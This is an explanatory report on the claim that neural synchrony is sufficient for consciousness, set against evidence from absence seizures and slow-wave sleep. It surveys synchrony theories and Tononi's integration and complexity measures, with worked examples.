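# Seizures, deep sleep and the claim that neural synchrony is enough for consciousness

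## What neural synchrony, absence seizures and slow-wave sleep are

Neural synchrony is a consistent timing relation between the activity of different neurons or brain areas. Several theories tie it to consciousness, and the strongest version holds that neurons firing in step are enough to produce a conscious experience. The standard objection is that much of the brain also appears to fire in step during absence seizures and slow-wave sleep, when awareness fades. In an absence seizure, which lasts some seconds and is most common in children, the person stops, stares and does not respond. Slow-wave sleep is the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, meaning sleep outside the rapid-eye-movement (REM) stage. The strength of the objection depends on what "in step" means, which in turn depends on how researchers record and measure synchrony.

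### Action potentials, rhythms and the EEG

A neuron signals by firing an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its output fibre to its synapses, which are its contacts with other neurons. The pulse triggers a smaller, slower voltage change in the receiving cell, called the postsynaptic potential. According to the *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, an action potential measures 70 to 110 millivolts and lasts about 0.3 milliseconds (ms), while a postsynaptic potential measures 0.1 to 10 millivolts and lasts 10 to 20 ms.

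A brain rhythm occurs when the activity of many neurons repeatedly rises and falls together. Researchers name rhythms by their frequency in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). The alpha rhythm runs at 8 to 12 Hz, beta at 14 to 30 Hz and gamma at roughly 30 to 90 Hz. Most synchrony theories rely on gamma, in which a single cycle lasts between 11 and 33 ms.

The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the summed electrical activity of many neurons, usually through electrodes on the scalp. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) traces it to Richard Caton, a Liverpool physician who described currents from the brains of rabbits, cats and monkeys in 1875, and to Hans Berger, who began publishing human recordings in 1929. An EEG picks up mostly postsynaptic potentials. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) explains that currents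 from many cells have to overlap in time to add up to a measurable signal. Pulses lasting a fraction of a millisecond seldom overlap, while events of 10 or 20 ms do so easily. A scalp electrode also blends the activity of 10 square centimetres of tissue or more, and under most conditions its signal has little discernible relation to the firing of individual neurons.

A large EEG wave is therefore good evidence that many synapses were active at about the same time, since scattered currents would largely cancel, but it reveals little about how precisely the neurons fired together. Suppose the contributions of many neurons are spread over 30 ms. In a wave that repeats three times a second, each cycle lasts 333 ms, so the spread takes up less than a tenth of the cycle and the contributions add up to a tall wave. In a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, each cycle lasts only 25 ms, so the same spread would make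 the rhythm disappear from the recording. The slow wave would look much the same whether the neurons fired within 1 ms of each other or within 30 ms.

The EEG of an alert person shows small, fast waves, and textbooks have long called it "desynchronised". Ahmed and Cash think this is a misnomer. They argue that more cells are active in alert wakefulness than in sleep but act together in smaller groups, and that during gamma rhythms the neurons in those groups fire together within single cycles. On this account, waking and deep sleep both involve synchrony, but it differs in speed and extent.

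### How researchers measure synchrony

No single number fully describes synchrony. *The Endocannabinoid System Activation as a Neural Network Desynchronizing Mediator* notes that the literature defines both "synchronization" and "hypersynchronization" loosely. In this report, hypersynchrony means synchrony that is stronger, more widespread or longer-lasting than in normal waking activity.

A common measure for EEG signals is phase locking, the tendency of two signals to keep the same position relative to each other within a rhythm's cycle. Glaba, Latka and colleagues (2023), in *EEG phase synchronization during absence seizures*, take two electrodes, find the phase difference Δφ between them at each moment, and average over one second:

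γ = ⟨sin Δφ⟩² + ⟨cos Δφ⟩²

The angle brackets stand for the average over time. If the phase difference is spread evenly over all values, both averages are zero and γ is 0, whereas γ is 1 if the phase difference never changes. γ can be 1 even when the signals peak at different times. If two signals always stay a quarter of a cycle apart, the sine of their phase difference is always 1 and the cosine is always 0, so they count as perfectly locked, although at 3 Hz their peaks would be 83 ms apart.

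For action potentials, the usual method is to cut the recording into time bins, count how often each neuron fires in each bin, and calculate the correlation between the two series of counts. A correlation of 1 means that the counts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation. The width of the bin sets the time scale, as *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* explains, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Here are two invented neurons over one second:

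| Stretch of time | Neuron A fires at (ms) | Neuron B fires at (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | 12, 71, 148 | 33, 104, 187 |
| 200–400 ms | silent | silent |
| 400–600 ms | 427, 476, 561 | 409, 518, 583 |
| 600–800 ms | silent | silent |
| 800–1,000 ms | 818, 893, 942 | 847, 866, 979 |

In 200 ms bins, both neurons have the counts 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, so their correlation is exactly 1. Dividing the same one-second period into 5 ms bins gives 200 bins. Each neuron fires in nine of them, but the two never fire in the same bin, so their correlation is about −0.05, close to zero. The neurons share a slow alternation between activity and silence, but their action potentials have no fixed relation within the active periods.

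Researchers use both bin widths. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* uses 200 ms bins for its main results, and *Neural Synchrony Gives Rise to Amplitude- and Duration-Invariant Encoding* uses 5 ms bins for its synchrony measure. Living networks can behave like the invented pair. *On the Dynamics of the Spontaneous Activity in Neuronal Networks* reports experiments on 15 networks of leech neurons and 10 of hippocampal neurons. In 20 ms bins, the number of action potentials per bin followed the pattern expected from independent firing for all the leech networks and seven of the hippocampal ones. In 500 ms bins, the pattern suggested correlated firing in both kinds of network.

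Other measures test more generally whether two EEG signals are statistically dependent. Coherence measures how steady the relation between two signals is at a given frequency. Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other, and it requires no shared rhythm. Like phase locking, these scores can rise simply because neighbouring scalp electrodes pick up activity from some of the same tissue. Glaba and colleagues stress that their results also depend on the choice of reference electrode, the one against which the others are measured.

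### What an absence seizure looks like

In an absence seizure, a child abruptly stops mid-sentence or mid-game and stares. Her face loses expression, and she does not answer when spoken to. She may blink, smack her lips or fumble with her hands. According to Glaba and colleagues, these seizures typically last 3 to 20 seconds, with a median of 10. She then carries on almost at once, though she may need a moment to find her place. Childhood absence epilepsy begins between the ages of 4 and 10 in otherwise normal children and can cause many seizures a day, of which parents notice only about 6%.

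The EEG changes as abruptly as the behaviour. A spike-and-wave discharge appears across the whole scalp, with a sharp deflection (the EEG spike) and a broad slow wave alternating about three times a second. Tononi and Koch (2008), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, interpret each cycle as large numbers of neurons firing together and then falling silent together.

In the 65 patients Glaba and colleagues studied, the phase-locking index averaged 0.28 between seizures and 0.79 in the first full second of a seizure. They calculated the index at about 12 Hz because seizure and non-seizure activity differed most there, so these figures do not describe gamma. The values during and between seizures still overlapped too much for the index alone to detect seizures reliably. In about half the patients, the discharge was disorganised, with short breaks in the rhythm or in the synchrony between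 electrodes.

According to Tononi and Koch, unresponsiveness also varies between people and between seizures in the same person, and simple repetitive acts such as tapping or counting sometimes continue undisturbed while anything more complex stops.

### What slow-wave sleep looks like

Slow-wave sleep occurs mostly in the first part of the night. The sleeper lies still with closed eyes and is hard to rouse, and large, slow waves dominate the EEG. During these waves, cortical neurons alternate between an active up state and a silent down state, once a second or less often. According to Tononi and Koch, neurons fire at waking rates during the up state, which lasts around a second, and the down state lasts a tenth of a second or more. The waves are so large because almost every cortical neuron takes part and connections within the cortex coordinate the neurons across its surface.

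Experimenters find out what sleepers experience by waking them and asking what was going through their minds. People woken from REM sleep almost always report a dream. Early in the night, when slow waves are prevalent, people sometimes report nothing when woken, and Tononi and Koch call this the only phase of healthy adult life in which people may deny having experienced anything. At other times, people woken early in the night give short, thought-like reports, and those woken from non-REM sleep later in the night can give long, dreamlike ones.

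### Experience, response and memory

In this debate, "consciousness" means having any kind of experience. An observer of a seizure or a sleeper can find out whether the person responds at the time and whether she remembers anything later, but doesn't see the experience itself. A person can have an experience without responding, or without remembering it afterward.

Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. During cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone, people with narcolepsy can collapse and lie for minutes unable to move or signal while aware of everything around them. Dreamers have vivid experiences but respond to hardly anything.

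Under anaesthesia, patients can have experiences that they don't later remember. Anaesthetists measure inhaled drugs against the dose that stops half of patients from moving in response to a surgical cut. Tononi and Koch report that 10–20% of that dose causes amnesia, but that it takes around 30–40% to stop half of patients from responding to spoken commands. At doses between these two levels, a patient can answer a question and later have no memory of it.

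Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and consciousness researcher at the University of Wisconsin, tried to apply the distinction to himself. Carl Zimmer reported in The New York Times (2010) that before an operation in 2007, Tononi suggested that the anaesthetist tie a band around his arm to keep out the muscle-blocking drug. He could then have kept lifting a finger until he lost awareness, but the anaesthetist was not interested. Tononi also told Zimmer that when patients with brain injuries fail a test of awareness in a scanner, the missing response is "not proof of anything". The same caution applies to a child who does not answer during a seizure. She may have no experience, or she may have one but be unable to respond, or may forget it afterwards.

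### The argument against sufficiency

Zimmer's article also contains the best-known version of the objection. In seizures that take away consciousness, Tononi pointed out, brain waves become more synchronised. If synchrony were the key to consciousness, seizures ought to make people "hyperconscious" instead of unconscious. The word comes from Zimmer's paraphrase, but Tononi had already put the point in print with Koch. Synchrony theorists hold that neurons firing together bind the features of a scene into one experience. If most of the cortex fired together, Tononi and Koch reasoned, the binding should be maximal, and yet consciousness vanishes. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

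1. In absence seizures and slow-wave sleep, much of the brain is highly synchronous.
2. In those states, awareness is absent.
3. Therefore synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness.

The logic is sound, because one genuine case of synchrony without consciousness would show that synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness. The "hyperconscious" version also assumes that more synchrony means more consciousness. A theorist who thinks synchrony only has to reach a threshold can reject that assumption and deny that seizures should heighten experience, but she still has to explain why seizures do not leave experience intact.

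Both premises are claims of fact, and the second is open to the doubts about response and memory. The first counts against a synchrony theory only if "synchronous" means the same thing in the premise as in the theory. Most synchrony theories concern firing coordinated within gamma cycles of 11 to 33 ms. The spike-and-wave discharge repeats about every 333 ms, and the slow oscillation of sleep every second or more. Cells can share a slow alternation without any finer coordination, like the two neurons in the table. Tononi and Koch acknowledged in 2008 that nobody knew whether gamma synchrony disappears in early non-REM sleep, under anaesthesia or in seizures. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* reports that intracranial recordings have since shown widespread gamma activity in people unconscious from convulsive seizures. However, strong gamma activity in many places does not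 by itself mean that those places are synchronized.

Not all seizures look synchronous on every measure, either. In *Why Tononi Is Wrong*, O Nualláin and Doris (2014) analysed recordings from 64 electrodes placed directly on one patient's brain. A single shared pattern explained 97% of the variation in sleep, 93% at rest while awake and only 63% during a seizure. They concluded that the seizure was the most complex of the three states. Data from one patient with an unspecified kind of seizure cannot settle anything about absence seizures, but the result is a reason not to infer premise 1 from the word "seizure" alone. The waking figure was also nearly as high as the sleeping one, which suggests that this measure does not track awareness.

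Even if both premises are granted, synchrony could still be necessary for consciousness. Disproving that would take a case of awareness without synchrony, and seizures and deep sleep are cases of synchrony without awareness. Tononi and Koch allow that there may be no case of awareness without synchrony, at least in mammalian brains. Synchrony could also be one of several conditions that are sufficient only together, or the relevant kind could be synchrony confined to particular groups of neurons, which a discharge across the whole cortex would overwhelm. Tononi and Koch need a separate argument against necessity, and they base it on very simple experiences. Seeing nothing but pure blue, or hearing one loud sound, is fully conscious and seems to contain no separate parts for synchrony to bind.

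## The view that synchrony gives rise to conscious experience

Someone talking with a friend sees the colour, shape and movement of a face and hears words coming from it, but has a single experience of one person speaking. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, use this example to explain the binding problem, which is how activity scattered across different brain areas comes to represent one object. In monkeys, neurons in the cortical area MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and those in area V4 to colour and shape. Nobody had found an area whose neurons respond to everything the animal sees. Synchrony theories began as an answer to the binding problem, and several theorists then extended that answer to consciousness.

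### How timing could bind features

Crick and Koch reject the idea that the brain could have a separate neuron for every object it might see, because there are too many combinations of shape, colour, depth, motion and position. They accept that some binding is built in. A neuron that responds to a line, for instance, already combines the points along it. Practice can also build strong connections between the neurons that respond to familiar things, such as letters. The neurons that respond to the features of an unfamiliar object probably have no strong connections with one another, so the brain has to link them quickly and briefly.

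Seeing two objects at once creates a further difficulty. If the neurons for each colour and shape respond to it anywhere in view, a red square and a green circle together make the neurons for red, green, square and circle fire. A red circle and a green square would make the same four groups fire, so firing rates alone do not show which colour goes with which shape.

In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that timing could carry the missing information. The red and square neurons might fire together at 0, 25 and 50 ms, and the green and circle neurons at 12, 37 and 62 ms. All four groups fire equally often, but their timing pairs each colour with a shape. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe how the groups of Reinhard Eckhorn and the Frankfurt neurophysiologist Wolf Singer developed this idea into the "temporal binding hypothesis".

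Andreas Engel, who worked with Singer, illustrates the hypothesis in *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness* (1998) with a picture of a woman and her cat. Neurons that respond to features of the woman fire within milliseconds of one another, as do neurons that respond to features of the cat, but the timing between the two groups is not consistent. This pattern can be called selective synchrony, meaning brief synchrony within particular groups of neurons that differs from stimulus to stimulus and leaves other groups out of step. The early evidence came from the visual cortex of cats, where two neurons about 7 mm apart showed more strongly correlated oscillations, at about 50 Hz, when one long bar moved across the animal's view than when two shorter bars did.

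Timing can only matter if the neurons that receive the signals respond to it. They do, because each postsynaptic potential fades quickly and later ones add to whatever is left of it. Suppose ten pulses reach a neuron, each raises its voltage by 1 millivolt, and each rise decays with a time constant τ of 10 ms. If successive pulses arrive d ms apart, the voltage after the last one is:

V = 1 + e^(−d/τ) + e^(−2d/τ) + … + e^(−9d/τ)

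| Gap between pulses (ms) | First pulse to last (ms) | Peak rise (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 2.5 | 22.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.6 |

If this neuron needs a rise of 8 millivolts to fire, ten pulses within 4.5 ms will trigger it, but the same ten pulses spread over most of a 40 Hz gamma cycle will not. The numbers are invented, and a real neuron can also reach its threshold because more inputs are active or because they fire faster. Synchrony has the advantage of strengthening a signal without extra action potentials.

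Engel also reports direct evidence that a timing difference of a few milliseconds can change what a brain does. He and his colleagues electrically stimulated two sites in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs eye movements. When the pulses at the two sites coincided, the resulting eye movement was the average of the movements each site produced alone. When the pulses were 5 or 10 ms apart, the eyes moved in the same direction but about twice as far. This is good evidence that the receiving circuits are sensitive to timing, although it concerns eye movements and not experience.

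In *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness* (2015), Singer describes a second mechanism, which relies on rhythms. An oscillating neuron responds readily to input in one part of each cycle and poorly in another. How well two groups of neurons communicate therefore depends on whether each group's signals arrive while the other is receptive. The brain could connect and disconnect groups by shifting the timing of its rhythms, without changing its wiring.

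### From binding to consciousness

The theorists' claims differ in strength, but the word "correlate" can make this hard to see. In everyday use, a correlate merely accompanies something. Tononi and Koch define the neural correlates of consciousness as the minimal neuronal mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept, which is a much stronger relation.

Engel reads Crick and Koch's 1990 paper as implicitly assuming that synchronous oscillations are sufficient for awareness, but Crick and Koch do not call synchrony sufficient on its own. They propose that attention first selects the most conspicuous location in a scene. Feedback, perhaps through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, then makes the neurons that respond to the object there oscillate together at 40 to 70 Hz. These oscillations activate working memory, which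 holds a few items for some seconds. Crick and Koch admit that no experiment supported the idea that the oscillations activate memory, and they call the theory "a program for research rather than a detailed model".

They don't claim that synchrony is necessary for all awareness either. Attending to one object at a time would seem to leave us unaware of the rest of the scene, so they tentatively suggest a "fleeting awareness" that holds a great deal for a fraction of a second and does not need this kind of binding.

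From the start, Crick and Koch proposed that only some of the active neurons in the visual cortex take part in the oscillations, and that separate objects need separate oscillations. They suggested that attention has a limited capacity because only a few distinct oscillations can coexist. Koch later rejected the whole idea that synchrony is enough for consciousness, and published an objection to it with Tononi in 2008.

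Engel and Singer have mostly claimed that synchrony is necessary. Their main evidence came from an experiment on cats that saw a different pattern with each eye. Synchrony was higher for the pattern the cat followed with its eyes, but firing rate was not. Engel concludes that these data support necessity but not sufficiency. In *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999), Engel, Fries and colleagues repeat that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. They also reject the label "40-Hz thesis". They consider synchrony essential but not oscillation, although they think gamma rhythms may be especially good at synchronising distant areas. In *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001), Engel and Singer proposed that synchrony with millisecond precision "may be crucial for conscious processing".

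Even the claim that synchrony is necessary for consciousness was controversial. Ian Gold objected that every conscious percept is also bound, so the cat experiment could not show whether synchrony was needed for consciousness or only for binding. Engel and colleagues replied that binding can occur without consciousness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight: they respond to objects they deny seeing, and experiments suggest that their brains still bind some of the objects' features. This reply creates a problem for the view that synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, because if synchrony also does the binding in these people, they have selective synchrony without awareness.

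Valerie Hardcastle suggested instead that synchrony might only indicate that consciousness is present, or might support it indirectly, as the brain's oxygen supply does. Engel and colleagues conceded that their experiment did not prove that synchrony has a causal role. Proof would require abolishing synchrony while leaving everything else about the neurons' activity unchanged, which they thought was unlikely to be possible in vertebrates soon. They cited insect experiments in which drugs that blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates made the animals worse at telling stimuli apart. This supports a causal role for synchrony in perception, but leaves open whether it has one in consciousness.

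By 2015 Singer had made the requirement more specific, arguing that synchrony is too common in the brain to be the correlate of consciousness "without further specification". Conscious processing may differ in how far the synchrony extends and how precise and stable it is. Singer expects distant areas that process a stimulus to synchronise in the beta and gamma rhythms when a person becomes aware of it, and only smaller, local groups of neurons to synchronise when the person remains unaware. On this account, conscious experience arises only if the brain binds widely distributed information into one coherent representation.

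Closer to Truth's *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary of the theory Singer developed with the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni, states that consciousness "is the brain's large-scale synchrony in motion". Melloni checked the summary in 2025. If consciousness and this kind of synchrony are the same thing, each is necessary and sufficient for the other. Singer is more cautious in his own paper, where he calls large-scale synchrony a likely correlate of consciousness.

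Rodolfo Llinás placed the mechanism in the thalamocortical system: the cortex, the thalamus and the two-way connections between them. As Engel summarises the proposal, arousal and awareness require the binding of sensory information through interactions between "specific" and "nonspecific" loops. Specific loops connect parts of the thalamus with the cortical areas for particular senses, while nonspecific loops reach much more of the cortex. This is a claim of necessity. The mechanism is selective to the extent that different sensory content involves different specific loops. In *Binding and Consciousness*, Revonsuo and Newman (1999) place Llinás's ideas alongside those of Singer and of Crick and Koch, as hypotheses about how binding relates to consciousness.

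Francisco Varela and his colleagues were less committed to gamma. In *The brainweb* (2001), they argue that a unified "cognitive moment" relies on coordination between specialised regions. The mechanisms were still largely unknown, but they considered synchrony "over multiple frequency bands" the most plausible. Their language suggests that synchrony is necessary for unified cognition, but their abstract does not say that it is sufficient for consciousness. The links they describe form and dissolve, so a permanently synchronised brain does not fit their account. Müller (2022), in *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction*, explains that Varela's group distinguished local synchrony, across less than a centimetre of tissue, from large-scale synchrony over longer distances. Signals take about 4 to 6 ms to travel between neurons in local synchrony and 8 to 10 ms in large-scale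 synchrony.

In the global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed into a theory of the brain, synchrony has a supporting role. As Singer describes it, people become aware of a signal when it is strong enough, or attention boosts it enough, to "ignite" coordinated activity in a widespread network of cortical neurons. Long-distance synchrony would be part of this ignition and a sign that it had happened. The signal is conscious because the whole network has access to it. On this theory, only some content becomes conscious, because most signals never ignite the network.

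### Which claims the seizure argument refutes

These positions differ in the kind of synchrony they involve and in whether synchrony is supposed to be sufficient or necessary for consciousness. Each claim would need a different kind of counterexample.

| Claim | Who holds it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Any synchrony is sufficient | None of the theorists above | Loss of awareness during any strong synchrony, even a shared 3 Hz rhythm |
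| Gamma synchrony is sufficient | The "40-Hz thesis" in its strongest form, which Engel and colleagues reject | Loss of awareness while gamma synchrony continues |
| Selective synchrony is sufficient | Closer to Truth's summary, for large-scale synchrony; Crick and Koch as Engel reads them | Loss of awareness while the selective patterns continue |
| Selective synchrony is necessary | Engel and Singer | Awareness without selective synchrony |

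If its premises hold, the seizure argument refutes the claim that any neural synchrony is sufficient for consciousness. It refutes the claim that gamma synchrony is sufficient only if the neurons are also synchronised within gamma cycles during a seizure. It does not refute the claim about selective synchrony, because selective synchrony keeps groups of neurons distinct and a discharge that synchronises most of the cortex does the opposite.

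Separate groups of synchronous neurons were already part of Crick and Koch's proposal in 1990, so theorists did not add this condition to escape the objection. The binding problem also requires separate groups. If the neurons for red, green, square and circle all fired at the same moments, timing would no longer show which colour belonged to which shape. On the temporal binding hypothesis, binding therefore fails when all the neurons fire together, which is the case where Tononi and Koch expected it to be greatest.

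Anyone who thinks synchrony is sufficient for consciousness has to explain why, if a seizure binds everything to everything, the child has no experience instead of a single blurred one. Engel can answer that awareness needs structured representations and that the seizure destroys the structure. But that answer makes synchrony between neurons one of several requirements, so it gives up the idea that synchrony alone produces experience.

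Other evidence counts against the claim that synchrony is necessary for consciousness. In *It's Not Just About the Contents*, a commentary on Singer's paper, Noreika points out that gamma synchrony between distant cortical areas is virtually absent in cats during REM sleep, the stage when people usually have their most intense dreams. If cats dream too, large-scale gamma synchrony is not necessary for experience, but cats cannot report whether they dream. Noreika also notes that gamma activity can increase under the anaesthetic ketamine. This is weaker evidence against sufficiency because, as with convulsive seizures, increased gamma activity does not establish synchrony between areas.

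### What the theorists said about sleep, seizures and desynchronisation

Crick and Koch thought that consciousness was probably absent in slow-wave sleep and under deep anaesthesia. They knew of experiments in which neurons in the visual cortex of cats responded in broadly the same way during slow-wave sleep as during waking, although neurons in the lower layers were often much less active. Those experiments predated the discovery of 40 Hz oscillations in visual cortex, so they could not show whether sleep abolished the oscillations. In an awake person, a sharp click produces four to six EEG waves about 25 ms apart, and Crick and Koch cited a claim that these waves disappear as a patient loses consciousness under anaesthesia. Their theory suggests that coordinated gamma activity should also be lost in deep sleep, but gamma rhythms do occur there.

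Neither Crick and Koch's paper nor Engel's lecture discusses epilepsy. Their answer to the seizure argument has to come from the rest of the theory, particularly the requirement that neurons responding to different objects fire out of sync with each other.

Singer gives desynchronisation a more active role. He discusses experiments on the attentional blink, in which people watch a rapid series of items and usually miss a second target that appears 200 to 500 ms after the first. In a 2004 study by Joachim Gross and colleagues, people who detected both targets had stronger long-distance beta synchrony in response to each, and a deeper drop in synchrony between them. Singer suggests that the drop helped to keep the two targets separate, and also cites a 1999 experiment by Varela's group in this context. He wants researchers to study how synchronised networks dissolve as well as how they form.

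Synchronised groups of neurons have to dissolve because experience changes quickly. People looking around a scene move their eyes about four times a second, so Singer reasons that the groups must be able to reorganise at least that often. A seizure that held the cortex in one repeating pattern for ten seconds would prevent about 40 such changes.

Noreika mainly objected that Singer had explained how particular contents enter consciousness but not what makes a brain conscious at all. In his reply, *State or content of consciousness?*, Singer (2015) accepts that these are different questions. He describes the brain states that support consciousness as highly complex and consciousness as a matter of degree, and he concludes that consciousness has no single neural correlate. Singer therefore relies on complexity to distinguish a waking brain from a sleeping or seizing one, and complexity is also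 central to the rival view that consciousness needs differentiated activity.

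## The view that consciousness needs differentiation as well as integration

Singer drew on an idea already central to a rival theory, that of Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, when he called the brain states behind consciousness highly complex. Tononi and Edelman (1998), in *Consciousness and complexity*, argued that every experience is both integrated and differentiated, and that the brain activity behind it must be too. Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system depend on one another. Differentiation is the number of distinct states the system can enter. Neurons that all fire together are strongly integrated, but as a group they can do little except fire or fall silent. On this view, synchrony could at most provide the integration that consciousness needs, not the differentiation.

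### The photodiode and the camera

Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) argues for this view with two thought experiments. In the first, a person sits in front of a blank screen and says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. Next to her, a photodiode (a simple light sensor) beeps when the screen is on. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything.

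Tononi attributes the difference to the number of alternatives that the photodiode and the person each rule out. Information theory measures this in bits. A toss of a fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and yields 1 bit, while a roll of a fair die has six and yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The photodiode has two states, so it generates 1 bit. The person could have seen any frame of any film instead of the lit screen, and each frame would have put her brain in a different state. By seeing light, she rules out all these alternatives, whether or not she thinks of them.

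The amount of information in an experience does not depend on how elaborate the scene is. Seeing a plain blue field rules out other experiences just as seeing a crowded street does. The theory can therefore explain why a simple experience, such as Tononi and Koch's example of pure blue, is fully conscious.

A large repertoire of states is not enough for consciousness, however. A one-megapixel camera whose sensors are either on or off has 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to give every film frame its own state, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Its million photodiodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into separate sensors would not change how it performs. A person, by contrast, can't experience the left half of her visual field independently of the right, or the colours of a scene independently of its shapes. Surgeons can separate the two halves of the visual field by cutting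 the fibres between the brain's hemispheres, and Tononi takes the result to be two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire.

Most neuroscientists would accept the assumption that two different experiences always involve two different brain states. If so, a brain capable of many experiences must have many available states. It is less certain that a unified experience requires neurons that causally depend on one another, because people can notice the unity through introspection but not what produces it.

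A critic could also ask why states that the brain never enters should matter to what someone is experiencing now. Tononi answers that physical quantities can be dispositions and still be real. An object's mass is the resistance it would offer to acceleration, and it has that mass even when nobody pushes it. He also imagines a patient who wakes from a coma for one second and then relapses. She is conscious during that second even though her brain has no time to go through its repertoire of states. The analogy with mass shows that the idea is coherent, but not that consciousness is such a disposition.

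### The dynamic core

Edelman and Tononi attributed experience at any one time to a "dynamic core" rather than to the whole brain. This core is a large cluster of neurons, mostly in the thalamocortical system, that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The cluster has to become integrated within a fraction of a second and still have a great many states available. Tononi's statement of the hypothesis in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness* attributes consciousness to interactions between groups of neurons that are both integrated and specialised, not to any property of brain cells themselves.

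The core is dynamic because neurons can join or leave it without any change in the brain's wiring. Auditory neurons might belong to it while someone listens to music and drop out when she becomes absorbed in a picture. The same neurons, firing in the same way, would then contribute to experience at one time but not at another.

The cerebellum is Tononi's main example of activity without enough integration. It has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but damage to it has little direct effect on experience. Its cortex is divided into patches that tend to work independently, and distant patches interact little. Deep sleep and seizures would be examples of the opposite problem, in which neurons interact but have too few distinct states.

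Tononi (2005), in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain*, lists deep sleep and absence seizures among the facts a theory of consciousness has to explain. Cortical neurons fire almost as much in deep slow-wave sleep as in waking, and during absence seizures their firing is "high and synchronous", yet consciousness fades in both. Firing rates therefore cannot explain the difference. In a note to his 2004 paper, he suggested that a loss of "degrees of freedom" may explain absence seizures, but the only evidence he cited was his own unpublished results. For sleep, he cited computer simulations he had made with Sean Hill.

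### Neural complexity

Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already proposed a way to measure the combination of integration and differentiation in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). It starts from entropy, which measures in bits how varied a system's states are:

H(X) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and the sum covers all the states of the system X. If X consists of n units x₁ to xₙ, its integration is the difference between the entropies of the units added together and the entropy of the whole:

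I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

Independent units have an integration, I(X), of zero, because the entropy of the whole system, H(X), equals the sum of the entropies of its units. Any dependence between the units lowers H(X) below that sum and so raises I(X).

Neural complexity compares the integration of the whole system with that of its parts:

C = Σₖ [(k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩]

The sum runs over subset sizes k from 1 to n, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of k units. If integration were proportional to size, a subset of k units would contain k/n of the total. C adds up the amounts by which the subsets' average integration falls short of that share. It is large when small groups of units are nearly independent but large groups are not, which is how the 1994 paper characterises segregation and integration. C can also be calculated by splitting the system in two in every possible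 way, averaging the mutual information between the subset and the remaining units for each subset size, and halving the sum of these averages over all sizes.

If eight units are each on half the time and off the other half, independently of one another, they have 256 equally likely patterns, so H(X) is 8 bits. Integration is 0 for the whole set, I(X), and for every subset, so C is 0.

If all eight units are always in the same state, they have only two patterns, all on and all off. H(X) is then 1 bit, and I(X) is 8 − 1 = 7 bits. Any subset of k units has an integration of k − 1 bits.

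The third system uses the extended Hamming code, which engineers use to detect and correct errors, to spread four random bits over eight units. Four units carry the random bits a, b, c and d. Each of the other four is assigned one of the groups abc, abd, acd and bcd, and is on when an odd number of bits in its group are on. The system has 16 patterns, so H(X) and I(X) are both 4 bits. Any three units are independent. Of the 70 possible groups of four units, 14 contain one bit of integration each, so the average is 0.2 bits. The states of any five units determine the states of the other three.

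| Subset size k | Identical units: proportional share | Identical units: actual average | Hamming code: proportional share | Hamming code: actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.375 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 5.25 | 5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 7 | 6.125 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Total | 31.5 | 28 | 18.0 | 10.2 |

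Subtracting the totals gives a complexity of 3.5 bits for the identical units and 7.8 bits for the Hamming code. The first figure agrees with a formula in Buzzi and Zambotti's *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (2009), which uses a version of the measure adjusted for the size of the system. For eight on-off units that are totally synchronised, the formula gives 7/9 of a bit. Multiplying by (n + 1)/2, or 4.5, removes the adjustment and gives 3.5 bits.

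Perfect synchrony therefore scores low but not zero. The 1994 paper also describes complexity as low, but not absent, when the components are completely dependent. Units that never change state do score zero, because they have no entropy to share. *Approximate maximizers of intricacy functionals* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) proved an upper limit on complexity, which is 8 bits for eight on-off units. The identical units reach 44% of that limit and the Hamming code almost 98%. Relative to the limit, the score for perfect synchrony falls as units are added. With 1,000 units, it is 499.5 bits against a limit of 125,000, or 0.4%. A perfectly synchronised cortex would have a tiny fraction of the complexity possible for its size, but the measure doesn't set a level below which experience should vanish.

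The Hamming code also shows that high complexity does not require synchrony between pairs. None of its 28 pairs of units is correlated, so a researcher who measured only pairwise correlations would conclude that the units were independent. This matters for EEG research, where most synchrony measures compare two signals at a time. Buzzi and Zambotti proved that any large system close to the limit has a similar structure, in which most subsets of fewer than half the units are almost independent and most larger ones almost determine the whole.

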